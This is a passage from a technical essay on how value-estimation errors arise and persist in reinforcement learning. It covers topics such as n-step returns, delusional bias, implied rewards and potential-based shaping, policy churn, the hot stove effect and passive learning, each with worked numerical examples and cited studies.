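The n-step column is the best evidence about value errors, because only the target changed. In the puzzles and the maze, much of what looked like a limit on offline learning came from one-step bootstrapping. The comparison doesn't prove that accumulated bias was the cause, since n-step returns also propagate a distant reward back in fewer updates. But the network had five million updates to propagate rewards, and training five times longer significantly improved results only in the maze.

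The cubes point to a different problem. Longer returns didn't help there, while a two-level policy that only imitated the data, with no value function, succeeded 27% of the time, slightly better than SHARSA. Park and colleagues argue that even with perfect values, a policy can struggle to learn which action suits a distant goal, and this explanation fits the cube results better than value bias does. More data didn't reliably help either. SHARSA scored 36% on the cubes with 100 million transitions and 21% with a billion.

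Longer returns also need more data. With only a million transitions, the one-step version solved the 20-button puzzle 17% of the time and the n-step version never solved it. This is the bias-variance tradeoff again, because each n-step target sums more random outcomes.

Park notes in his post that n-step returns and two-level policies reduce the problem only by a constant factor. A 50-step return divides the number of bootstrapping steps by 50, but a task ten times as long still needs ten times as many. In 2025, Park thought that Q-learning did not yet scale to problems with more than about 100 meaningful decisions, and that most of reinforcement learning's large successes had come from on-policy methods, which rely much less on one-step bootstrapping. Methods that average over returns of many lengths, using the parameter λ, fall between one-step bootstrapping and full returns. If each update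 adds a bias b, the error settles at b(1 − γλ)/(1 − γ), which is about 0.30 when λ = 0.95, γ = 0.99 and b = 0.05.

### What a shorter horizon can hide

An n-step return replaces estimates with observed rewards, but those rewards depend on what the agent in the data did, which introduces a different bias in offline learning. Suppose a log records a maintenance manager who keeps a low-mileage engine, finds that the mileage is now high, and then fails to replace the engine for nine more periods. A ten-step target for the first decision includes nine rewards of 0.2 and comes to 3.61, even if it then bootstraps from the correct value of 4.31. The one-step target is 4.88, which is right for a manager who replaces the engine as soon as its mileage is high. The ten-step target is lower because it includes the effects of the nine later decisions not to replace the engine.

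Chung, Lee and Oh (2026) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* that, for n-step returns in general, it is unclear whose value the critic learns when the trajectories come from another policy. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the recorded behavior is close to optimal over short stretches. Chung and colleagues instead train a model to predict the state the agent's own policy would reach after any given number of steps. The model predicts that state directly, because predicting one step at a time would compound its errors. Averaged over 100 simulated tasks, their method's success rate was 14% higher than the strongest alternative's. However, the model also learns by bootstrapping, so it could accumulate errors too.

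Nidadala and Guthi (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that shortening the horizon can make good and bad policies impossible to tell apart, even with unlimited data and a perfect network. They gave three small examples in which learners that use only segments of H steps fail.

In the first example, the agent chooses left or right and then walks down a corridor with no further choices. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 if it went left and 0 if it went right. The learner trains on segments that begin after the choice and stop before the end. Those segments look the same whichever way the agent went, so no method that depends on them alone can learn to go left. In the third example, the two choices lead to separate corridors, but the learner's internal representation is the same for both, and the segments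 again stop before the states that would distinguish them.

The second example concerns the objective itself. At each step the agent can take a greedy action, which earns a reward of 1, or a patient one, which earns nothing. If it has ever acted greedily, it receives a penalty of M at the end. Suppose there are 51 steps and M is 100. A learner that counts only the rewards before the penalty will value always acting greedily at 51 and always acting patiently at 0. The true returns are −49 and 0, and the loss from choosing greedily grows without limit as M increases.

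Nidadala and Guthi conclude that shortening the horizon is safe only if the segments contain enough information to identify the best policy, a condition they call *H-sufficiency*. A high benchmark score doesn't establish that the condition holds, because the benchmark's tasks may have no important consequences beyond the segment.

The proofs are correct for the learners they describe, but they don't directly refute the method Park and colleagues used. An n-step return that bootstraps at the end of its segment still includes an estimate of what happens afterwards. In the greedy example, the state records whether the agent has been greedy, so the penalty would lower the estimate at the end of a segment, which would in turn lower the estimated value of earlier choices. A learner that drops the final estimate avoids accumulated bias but also loses that information. Nidadala and Guthi describe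 their results as a complement to the earlier experiments, and the two are compatible. Bootstrapping less often reduces the opportunities for error, but a task with delayed consequences needs either some bootstrapping or returns long enough to include those consequences.

### Combining choices that no policy could make

So far, each error has started in an individual estimate. Q-learning can also go wrong by combining estimates that are reasonable separately. Tyler Lu and colleagues identified this problem in 2018 and called it *delusional bias*. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) explains how it arises from the maximum in the Q-learning target.

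Each update assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state, regardless of the choices that other updates assume. This does no harm with a table of values, because the agent can choose separately in every state. A neural network or other approximator shares parameters between states, so a choice in one state can restrict the choices available in another. The values may then describe a policy that the network cannot represent.

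Imagine a road that leads at even odds to one of two junctions. At the first junction, turning left pays 1 and turning right pays 0. At the second, the payments are reversed. Suppose the network is so limited that it can represent only policies that turn the same way at both. The best it can do is collect 1 half the time, for an average of 0.5. But training might proceed like this:

1. At one stage of training, the estimates favor left. An update for the approach to the first junction assumes a left turn and learns a value close to 1.
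2. Later, the estimates have shifted to favor right. An update for the approach to the second junction assumes a right turn, and also learns a value close to 1.
3. An update for the road averages the two approaches and learns a value close to 1, ignoring discounting.

If another road gives a guaranteed reward of 0.7, the agent will pass it up for one that can give only 0.5 on average. Each turn was a sensible choice when the update assumed it, and each reward was accurate, but the estimate should not have counted both.

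More observations of the junctions wouldn't solve this, since the agent already has the payments right. Scoring actions with a second critic of the same design wouldn't either, because neither network could represent the required combination of turns. A more flexible network should help because it could represent more combinations. Su and colleagues also note that the problem may not arise in methods that evaluate one actual policy at a time, including policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly.

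Su and colleagues list possible consequences, including value errors of any size, estimates that diverge, and policies that keep switching back and forth. The most serious is that Q-learning may never find the best policy the network can represent. This is hard to avoid because, in the junction example, a learner that commits early to turning left has to give up the reward at the second junction, and it may not yet know which junction matters more.

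Lu and colleagues' original solution was to keep a separate set of values for every combination of choices that a single policy could make, and to pick the best set at the end. This provably removes the bias, but it needs a table of values and is impractical for large problems. The method in *ConQUR* approximates it in two ways. It searches over several value functions, each committed to a different set of choices, and it adds a penalty to the training loss. For each next state s′, the penalty compares every action a′ with σ(s′), the action that an earlier update assumed:

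penalty = Σ max(0, Q(s′, a′) − Q(s′, σ(s′)))

The penalty is zero when the network still ranks the assumed action highest. Otherwise, it grows with the amount by which the estimated values of other actions exceed that action's value. This pushes the network to keep to the choices already built into its values. Early choices rest on poor estimates, so the method can give more weight to recent ones.

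Su and colleagues found that these changes improved Q-learning in a variety of Atari games, sometimes dramatically, and that the penalty alone could improve both ordinary and double Q-learning. They took this as evidence that delusional bias occurs in practice. The evidence is indirect, because a penalty that discourages sudden changes of policy could also stabilize training for other reasons. But the gains with double Q-learning suggest that some of its remaining errors have little to do with taking the maximum over noisy estimates.

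## When a biased value function amounts to a different reward

An agent that chooses actions using incorrect value estimates can behave exactly like an agent with correct estimates for a different reward. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives that reward.

### Running the Bellman equation backwards

The Bellman equation for the best policy starts from a reward and the environment's *dynamics*, meaning the probabilities of each next state, and determines the values. With the same dynamics, it can also start from the values and determine a reward. For any Q-function, right or wrong, define

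R_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

This is the *implied reward*. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q is an optimal agent for it. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, gives a proof with two steps:

1. Moving the last term to the other side gives Q(s, a) = R_Q(s, a) + γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]. This is the Bellman equation for the best policy with R_Q as the reward, so Q satisfies it.
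2. No other function does. Suppose there were two solutions, and let D be the largest difference between them at any state and action. Their maxima at the next state would differ by at most D, and after discounting by at most γD. So D could be no larger than γD, which is possible only if D is zero.

In the bus-engine problem, suppose the faulty estimate for keeping a worn engine stays at 4.40 while Q-learning adjusts the rest of the table to fit it.

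| Mileage | Action | True reward | True value | Learned value | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.0 | 5.34 | 5.42 | 1.0 |
| Low | Replace | −0.5 | 4.31 | 4.38 | −0.5 |
| High | Keep | 0.2 | 4.08 | 4.40 | 0.44 |
| High | Replace | −0.5 | 4.31 | 4.38 | −0.5 |

All four learned values are wrong, but only one of the rewards they imply differs from the true reward. Never replacing a worn engine would be optimal if the reward for running one were 0.44 per period.

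The same holds for any bias that persists. Suppose learning settles at a point where each update still aims too high by an amount b(s, a), which may vary between states and actions. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + b(s, a) + γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

and subtracting the last term leaves R_Q = r + b. The agent is optimal for the true reward plus the bias. The agent that preferred a route of 50 steps to one of 10, because each update added 0.05, was therefore optimal for a reward of 0.05 a step on top of the reward at the goal.

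This also limits how much true return the agent can lose because of the bias. The agent's policy scores at least as well on r + b as the policy with the highest true return. Its loss of true return therefore cannot exceed the discounted surplus b that it collects minus the discounted surplus that the best policy would collect. An agent that keeps a worn engine forever collects a surplus of 0.24 a period, or 2.4 in total after discounting, and the best policy collects none, so the agent can lose at most 2.4. The actual loss is 2.31. If b is the same everywhere and the task never ends, every policy collects the same surplus and the loss is zero.

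Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an expert's behavior, use this rearrangement. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) trains only a Q-function on the expert's choices, then computes the reward from it. Its *inverse soft Bellman operator* is for agents that also receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. For the policy that maximizes reward plus this bonus, the operator replaces the maximum with a smoothed version, log Σ exp Q(s′, a′).

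The operator has another form for a fixed policy, which averages over the actions that policy takes. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) writes it without the randomness bonus as

r = (I − γP)Q

where I is the identity matrix and P holds the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to another under the policy. For a fixed policy, each Q-function matches exactly one reward and each reward exactly one Q-function.

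This form applies to actor-critic methods. *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a critic designed to underestimate values, and proves that the critic's estimates are the exact values of the actor's policy in an environment with the same dynamics but an altered reward. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) uses the same construction. The actor becomes optimal for the altered reward only once it has learned to take the actions that the critic ranks highest.

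### Finding where an error began

In the example of the fork, one route leads to a single action with a reward of 1.0, and the other leads to ten actions with a reward of 0.8 each. Noise in the value estimates made the second route look better. The average implied rewards show where this error occurs.

| Choice | True reward | Estimated value | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the fork, take the first route | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
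| At the fork, take the second route | 0 | 1.14 | 0 |
| The single action | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The action with the highest estimate of the ten | 0.8 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Each of the other nine | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The agent makes its mistake at the fork, but the implied reward there is correct. The implied reward is about 0.46 too high for one action at the end of the second route, whichever of the ten had its estimate raised most by errors. The agent behaves as if it preferred that action and chose its route to reach it.

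An engineer who compared only the values would find errors at both the fork and the end of the route. The implied reward separates the original error from those that bootstrapping passed along. More observations of the action where the error originated would help here, unlike more observations of the fork.

The surplus b is the average TD error with its sign reversed, so an engineer can estimate it from recorded transitions without a model of the dynamics. The estimate requires averaging over many transitions from similar states, because a single TD error also includes random variation in the reward and next state.

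### Biases that change the reward but not the choices

The implied reward can differ from the true one without changing the agent's behavior. Suppose the estimates for both actions at high mileage are too high by 1, and everything else is correct. The agent still replaces worn engines, because adding the same amount to every action in a state doesn't change their ranking. But the implied reward for replacing a worn engine is now 0.5 instead of -0.5, and the implied reward for keeping a low-mileage engine is 0.55 instead of 1.

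Adding an offset Φ(s) to every action in a state raises the highest value there by the same amount. The implied reward therefore changes by

Φ(s) − γ E[ Φ(s′) ]

In the example, this charges 0.9 for entering the high-mileage state and pays back 1 in the next period. After discounting, the two cancel.

Designers use the same cancellation on purpose. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced *potential-based shaping*, which gives an agent extra rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ(s), and each move earns an additional

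F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole path, each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so the two terms cancel. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ of the starting state remains. From a given starting state, the extra rewards therefore have the same total under every policy, so they cannot make one policy better than another, and the agent cannot gain by going around in circles.

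Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner can get the same effect from its starting values. Consider two Q-learning agents. The first receives the shaping rewards. The second doesn't, but its initial table is higher by Φ(s) for every action in each state s. For the same experience, the first agent's TD error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

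The second agent's table is higher by Φ(s′) at the next state and by Φ(s) at the current one, so its TD error is the same as the first agent's. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, the gap between them stays at Φ(s), and the same reasoning applies to the next experience. The two agents also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between action values within a state, as they do in nearly all commonly used policies.

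An initial error that is the same for every action in a state works like a shaping reward. It doesn't change the best policy but can strongly affect what the agent does while it learns. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent must find a goal, initial values that are too low can make the search time exponential in the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, optimistic initial values keep it polynomial.

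Multiplying every Q-value by the same positive number also leaves the ranking of actions unchanged and multiplies the implied reward by that number. But an agent that picks actions with probability proportional to exp Q will pick the highest-valued action more often if the number is above 1 and less often if it is below 1.

### What choices alone reveal about the reward

Such changes don't show in behavior, so an observer generally cannot work out an agent's reward from its choices. Kang (2026) states in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, for agents that receive a bonus for randomness, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by Φ(s) − γ E[ Φ(s′) ] for some potential Φ. Economists resolve the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In John Rust's original bus-engine model, that action is replacing the engine, and the modeler specifies the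 replacement cost.

Agents that always take the best action reveal less about their rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved that these agents' choices are compatible with a much larger set of rewards, because the reward for an action the agent never takes can be arbitrarily low. The behaviour of the agent that never replaces a worn engine is consistent with a reward of 0.44 for keeping one. It is equally consistent with the true reward for keeping one and a replacement cost of 1.5, or any other cost above 1.11.

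The critic contains information that the choices do not. Skalse and colleagues proved that if rewards depend only on the state and the action, a Q-function and the dynamics fully determine the reward. An engineer with the learned table could therefore tell that the error concerns keeping worn engines, not the cost of new ones.

### When an error in V does change choices

An offset that is harmless in Q can be harmful in V. Some agents learn only V and choose actions by looking one step ahead, ranking them by r + γ E[ V(s′) ]. If V is wrong by e(s), each action's score is wrong by γ E[ e(s′) ]. Different actions lead to different states, so this error can differ between actions and change their ranking.

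Suppose V at high mileage is too high by 1. Keeping a worn engine now scores 0.2 + 0.9 × 5.31 = 4.98, because its mileage will still be high next period. Replacing it still scores 4.31, because that leads to the low-mileage state. The agent therefore never replaces the engine, and any error above 0.26 would have the same effect. In contrast, the same error of 1 in both Q-values did not change the agent's choice.

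Errors in V can also bias the one-step TD error that trains an actor. If V(s) is off by e(s), the TD error changes by γe(s′) − e(s), which has the same form as a potential-based shaping reward. Shaping rewards don't change which policy is optimal because, when the agent sums them over its whole future, they cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. A single TD error includes only one of these rewards, so γe(s′) doesn't cancel and can favor some actions over others. If the actor instead learns from the full observed return minus V(s), the error contributes only −e(s), which shifts the scores of all actions in a state equally.

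### Small errors and sudden changes of policy

If no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). The optimal policy, however, can change abruptly, as Xu proved using the implied reward. Suppose two actions are tied for best in some state, and we raise the Q-value of one by a tiny ε, with the change fading out around it. The implied reward differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ), but the optimal policy must now always take that action in that state.

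Xu studies the reward that designers give to language models, where many continuations of a text may be about equally good. The proof applies equally to value bias because it starts by altering the values. When two actions have nearly equal values, a negligible bias can determine which one the agent chooses.

A tiny bias can change the policy abruptly without reducing the true return much, because the loss is at most the surplus that the agent collects. The choice between tied actions matters most when they differ in some way that the reward leaves out. When actions aren't tied, it takes a larger error to change the policy, but the true return can then drop suddenly. For example, the agent's policy stays the same as the implied reward for keeping a worn engine rises from 0.20 to 0.43. Just above 0.43, the agent stops replacing engines, and its true return from high mileage drops from 4.31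 to 2.0.

Randomness smooths the jump. Suppose an agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is a *temperature* that sets how random it is. Xu shows that if no Q-value changes by more than D, the probability of any action changes by at most D/(2α). In the engine problem, raising the estimate for "keep" from 4.08 to 4.40 has these effects:

| Agent | Keeps a worn engine, correct estimate | Keeps a worn engine, faulty estimate |
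|---|---|---|
| Always takes the highest value | 0% | 100% |
| α = 0.1 | 9% | 71% |
| α = 1 | 44% | 52% |

At α = 1 the error hardly matters, but that agent makes the wrong choice 44% of the time even with correct values.

Such flips are common in trained networks. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the highest-valued action changed as agents learned Atari games. With Double DQN, a single update using only 32 transitions changed the highest-valued action in about 9% of states. More than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates it would take to change that action in 10% of states, and their median guess was 1,000. In Pong, each update still changed it in about 5% of states after the agent's score had stopped improving.

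Small gaps between action values appear to contribute to the churn, since a method that widens them reduced it substantially. Churn doesn't require bootstrapping, as it stayed similar when Schaul and colleagues trained on Monte Carlo returns. It fell sharply when they froze most of the network and trained only a linear output, which suggests that deep networks spread each update to states outside the batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that such changes in the values and in the policy compound each other and bias later updates.

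Scores stayed stable despite the churn, so many of the flips probably did little harm. They even helped the agents explore, and in many games Double DQN learned well without any deliberate random actions. Because of churn, the highest-valued action in a single snapshot of a network is weak evidence of what the agent pursues, and a preference that survives thousands of updates is much stronger evidence.

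### Whether an implied reward is a goal

Every Q-function, including that of a randomly initialized network, has an implied reward, R_Q. Being optimal for R_Q is therefore no evidence that an agent has a goal, since the proof guarantees it for any Q-function. This might seem to make talk of goals empty, because any behavior would count as the perfect pursuit of something.

An effective goal also has to predict what the agent does in new situations, and an implied reward can fail to do so. For example, the agent that never replaces its engine has two explanations, a reward of 0.44 for keeping a worn engine or a replacement cost of 1.5. If a subsidy cuts the cost of every replacement by 0.3 and the agent works out its policy again, it should start replacing worn engines under the first explanation. Under the second, it should carry on as before because replacement is still too expensive.

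If the cause is an estimate stuck at 4.40, the agent will ignore the subsidy until it has relearned its other values, and then start replacing. The first explanation predicts this eventual choice correctly, but the implied reward for keeping a worn engine falls from 0.44 to −0.50, because the estimate stays fixed while the value of the next state rises.

The implied reward also depends on the dynamics. Suppose low-mileage engines begin to wear out faster, so that keeping one leads to high mileage 90% of the time instead of 50%. If the agent still uses its old table, it makes the same choice in each state, but the implied reward for keeping a low-mileage engine rises from 1.0 to 1.37. R_Q therefore describes an agent together with its environment. Skalse and colleagues proved a more extreme result for rewards that can also depend on the next state. A reward that fits a Q-function perfectly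 under one set of dynamics can have any average value under a second set, for actions whose outcomes differ between the two. This does not hold if rewards depend only on the state and action.

Some evidence suggests that implied rewards can be more than a restatement of the choices. Garg and colleagues found that the rewards they read off their Q-functions correlated strongly with the true rewards, which the learner had never seen. But Kang points out that the method fits the expert's choices equally well after any shift in Q that depends only on the state, so a penalty that favors small rewards determines which version is learned. The correlation shows that this penalty worked well in those tasks, but doesn't guarantee that it will in others.

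Whether a bias amounts to a different reward also depends on how simply the implied reward can be described. The implied reward of an Atari critic has a separate number for every combination of screen and action. If the biases are unrelated to one another, r + b is as complicated as the Q-function itself and gives no basis for predicting choices on screens outside the original set. A bias with a pattern can be described briefly, for example as "the true reward plus 0.05 a step", and this description predicts that the agent will also dawdle on routes it has never seen. Researchers can test such a description as Brown and Young tested their object scores, by fitting it to some choices and checking it on others. If it predicts the held-out choices better than the true reward does, the bias has given the agent a different effective goal.

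## Which errors the agent's own experience corrects

An agent that learns online acts on its estimates and sees the rewards that follow, which corrects some errors quickly. The errors that remain indefinitely are the ones that can give the agent a different effective goal.

### How an actor finds a critic's errors

An actor adjusts its policy in small steps toward actions the critic rates more highly, rather than comparing every action and taking the maximum. These steps also lead it toward actions whose value the critic overestimates.

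Suppose a robot arm applies a torque a to a joint, and the true value of this action is 5 − a², so the best torque is 0. The critic's error is equally likely to be +a or −a. If it is +a, the critic's estimate is 5 − a² + a, which peaks at a torque of 0.5, and the actor moves there. If it is −a, the actor moves to −0.5. Either way, the critic estimates 5.25 for an action worth 4.75, an overestimate of 0.5, even though its error averages zero at any given torque.

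Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved a general version of this for actors that output a single action and follow the critic's gradient. They compared two small updates to the same policy, one that follows the critic and one that follows the true values:

1. The critic rates the critic-led policy at least as highly as the truth-led policy, because the first update climbed the critic's own estimates.
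2. The truth-led policy has at least as high a true value as the critic-led one, for the same reason.
3. Suppose the critic doesn't underestimate the truth-led policy on average. Then its estimate for the critic-led policy is at least the true value of the truth-led one, which is at least the true value of the critic-led one.

The critic therefore overestimates the value of the policy the agent adopts, or at best estimates it correctly. The third step is an assumption, so the conclusion may not hold if the critic's estimates are already too low. The proof also covers only small updates, each of which may add very little bias. Fujimoto and colleagues were more concerned about a feedback loop in which the critic overestimates the value of a poor action, the actor takes that action more often, and later targets include the inflated value.

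"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" measured the bias in DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, as it learned to control two simulated walking robots over a million steps. The paper compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the true value, taken as the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes of the current policy, started from states in the agent's stored experience. DDPG clearly overestimated in both tasks. Scoring actions with a slowly updated copy of the critic, as in Double DQN, hardly helped, because the actor changes so gradually that the copy and the original stay nearly the same. Using two actors with two critics, as in double Q-learning, worked better but still overestimated. The paper's own method, TD3, takes the lower of two critics' estimates and greatly reduced the bias.

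These agents collected new data throughout training, but training evidently produced overestimates faster than this experience corrected them.

### Overvalued and undervalued actions

The effect of experience is easier to see without bootstrapping. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two machines, A and B, that each pay a fixed amount. It correctly values A at 1.0. It always picks the machine with the higher estimate, and each time it picks B, it moves its estimate for B halfway toward the payment it receives.

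| | B overvalued | B undervalued |
|---|---|---|
| True payment from B | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Initial estimate for B | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Estimate after one choice | 1.05 | 0.9 |
| Estimate after two choices | 0.925 | 0.9 |
| Estimate after 100 choices | 0.925 | 0.9 |
| Total loss after 100 choices | 0.4 | 20 |

The agent is drawn to the overvalued machine, tries it twice and gives it up, but it never tries the undervalued one. The initial error for the undervalued machine is smaller, 0.3 against 0.5, but the resulting loss over 100 choices is fifty times as large and keeps growing.

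Experience doesn't fully correct the overestimate either. Acting on an estimate reduces its error only until the error no longer affects the choice. Once the estimate for B falls below 1.0, the agent stops choosing B, so an error of 0.125 remains.

Random exploration would solve this particular problem. A single trial of the undervalued machine raises its estimate to 1.05, and the agent picks it from then on. But if payments vary, an unlucky run can push a correct estimate down, and the agent will then collect less of the evidence that would bring it back up.

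### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They offered it as an explanation for why people and organizations seem to dislike risk and change, which had usually been attributed to a trait such as risk aversion. They showed that simply repeating what has worked biases a learner against risky and novel alternatives. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, gives the example of people who return to restaurants they liked and avoid those where they had a bad meal, so they seldom find out whether the bad meal was unusual.

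The original theory assumed that learners avoid disappointing alternatives completely, but agents that explore at random still try them occasionally. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even when a bad first impression only reduces the number of later trials.

In Denrell's example, payments average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A learner observes two payments, then takes ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. The first average is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its expected distance from zero is about 0.56. After a good start, the first two payments make up 2 of 12 observations, so the final average falls to about 0.09 in expectation. After a bad start, they make up 2 of 3, so it rises only to about −0.38. The mean of the two is −0.14, although the learner only averaged what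 it saw. About 59% of such learners end up with a negative estimate.

The bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, and is −0.71 when the standard deviation is 5. Between two actions with the same average reward, a learner with this bias will tend to prefer the one whose rewards vary less. An observer would infer that the learner dislikes risk, although the reward does not penalize risk.

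Denrell proved that, for any distribution of payments, the learner's average is too low if the number of later trials strictly increases with the first average. The average is too high if the learner instead takes more trials after a bad start. Learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule give small samples less weight, and their beliefs are right on average across the population. But when payments and prior beliefs follow normal distributions, most of these learners still end up with a belief below the prior average.

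The bias disappears as the number of trials grows, so it matters most for actions the agent has rarely tried. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning also reduces it, because the learner is slower to repeat its successes. But such a learner also stays longer with alternatives that really are bad.

### Pessimistic underexploration

Fujimoto and colleagues argued that underestimation is far preferable to overestimation, because the actor avoids undervalued actions and so their values don't spread through its updates. But avoiding those actions also keeps the agent from getting the experience that would correct the underestimates.

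*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) identifies a problem it calls *pessimistic underexploration* in TD3 and SAC, two widely used actor-critic methods. Both train the actor on a deliberately low estimate of value. If that estimate has a false peak, the actor concentrates its choices there and rarely samples the distant actions that would reveal the error. The paper reports evidence of this in Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged robot. SAC's bonus for randomness keeps the range of actions from shrinking to nothing, but it doesn't direct the agent to look further away when the peak is false.

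Their solution, Optimistic Actor-Critic, uses one estimate to learn and a different one to explore. Suppose two critics value a familiar action at 5.0 and 5.2, and an unfamiliar one at 4 and 7. The lower estimates are 5.0 and 4, so a pessimistic agent stays with the familiar action even if the other is really worth 6. The optimistic estimate is

upper bound = mean of the two critics + β × half the difference between them

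With β = 1, this gives 5.2 for the familiar action and 7 for the unfamiliar one, so the agent has a reason to try the unfamiliar one. If 7 is too high, trying the action will lower the estimate. The method shifts exploration in the direction that raises the upper bound, but limits how far it can depart from the policy being learned. The actor and critics still train on the low estimate, so the optimism doesn't inflate their values.

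In 2019 this method learned more from the same amount of experience than any earlier method on Humanoid, a difficult simulated walking task. The result is only partial evidence that underexploration had been holding earlier methods back, because the new method also fixed a second inefficiency. TD3 and SAC explore equally in opposite directions, including back toward actions that recent policies have already tried.

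### When acting on an error doesn't correct it

In the example with two machines, each payment was direct evidence of the machine's value. A bootstrapped target is weaker evidence because it contains another estimate. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) compares the two cases. When an agent chooses an overvalued action, observes the true outcome and lowers its estimate, the paper calls this *corrective feedback*. It found that Q-learning with a neural network often lacks this feedback.

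A small tree of seven states illustrates the problem. The agent starts at the root, goes left or right twice, and receives a reward at one of four end states. It passes through the root in every episode, but if it chooses left and right equally often, it reaches each end state in only a quarter of episodes. The root's value depends on the estimates below it, so training on the root repeatedly only copies their errors upward. Because the estimates share parameters, these frequent updates can also spoil correct estimates lower in the tree.

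To test this, Kumar and colleagues gave a network every transition in a small environment, which ruled out missing data, and weighted the transitions by how often the current policy would visit them. When the network learned from true values, its errors fell most at the states the policy visited most. When it learned from bootstrapped targets, its errors at those states tended to grow for long periods. They also proved that in a family of tree-shaped problems, the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree, even if the network can represent the correct values almost perfectly.

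The method gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong, so that accurate values spread upward from the end states. Its final success rate was 50% higher than SAC's on a set of robot manipulation tasks. This suggests that the missing feedback causes problems in practice, not only in small trees.

### Learning from another agent's mistakes

Researchers can find out how much an agent's own mistakes contribute to its learning by removing those mistakes. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, based their method on a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. Held and Hein linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. Only that animal developed adequate vision.

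In the reinforcement learning version, the *tandem* setup, two Double DQN agents whose networks differ only in their random starting weights learn from the same batches of data in the same order. The active agent generates all the data by playing. The passive agent plays only when the researchers test it.

Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally did much worse than the active one. The two networks tended to agree about the actions that the active agent usually took but agreed less about the others. After 100 million steps, they disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states on average. Some of that disagreement must be harmless, since many actions in Atari are almost equally good, but the passive agent's lower scores show that some of it hurt performance.

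A difference in which errors get corrected explains this well. If the active network overrates a rare action, the active agent takes it, and the result enters the data that both networks learn from. If the passive network overrates a different action, that action goes untried, and the estimate stays too high until the passive network is tested.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether bootstrapping caused the passive network's poor performance by training it on targets computed from the active network. This eliminated its overestimation relative to the active network but closed only a small part of the gap in scores. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it. A passive agent can evidently fail even when its values are not generally inflated, because ranking a few actions wrongly is enough.

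In a second experiment, the researchers partly trained an agent and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept generating data, and the copy learned from that data. Although both started with the same policy, which often played nearly perfectly, the copy's scores fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. The same happened when it learned from complete observed returns, without bootstrapping. The copy's value estimates stayed accurate for actions in the data but became unreliable for other actions. More training on the same data made passive agents worse.

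When 10–20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, the gap with the active agent shrank substantially, and at 50% it vanished. The agent's own data may have helped because it showed the results of the actions the agent overrated, rather than simply because two players produce more varied data than one. Giving the passive agent a larger store of the active agent's data also adds variety, but this mostly delayed the decline, which makes the first explanation more likely.

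Later studies found the same effect in other settings. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) reports that the passive network's internal features also collapse to fewer independent dimensions than the active network's. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) found a version of it in groups of agents that pool their experience to explore more widely. Each agent generates only a small share of the data and can learn poorly from the others' data.

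*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its actor and critic on imagined experience. Across 31 tasks, passive agents often did worse than active ones. In a simple maze, the active agent's final route ran through places that were well covered in its data, with a median of 650 visits. The passive agents wandered into places with medians of 54.5 and 37 visits, where their models were unreliable, and never reached the goal. Inaccurate models only partly explained the gap. When a passive agent used an exact copy of the active agent's model at every step of training, it nearly caught up in one task but still fell far behind in another.

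Chen and colleagues also found that a little of an agent's own experience was enough to restore the active agent's performance. They let the agent collect new data only when its model made unusually large errors on the states it was visiting, and this new data amounted to less than 6% of the dataset on average.

### Agents that optimize an evaluation

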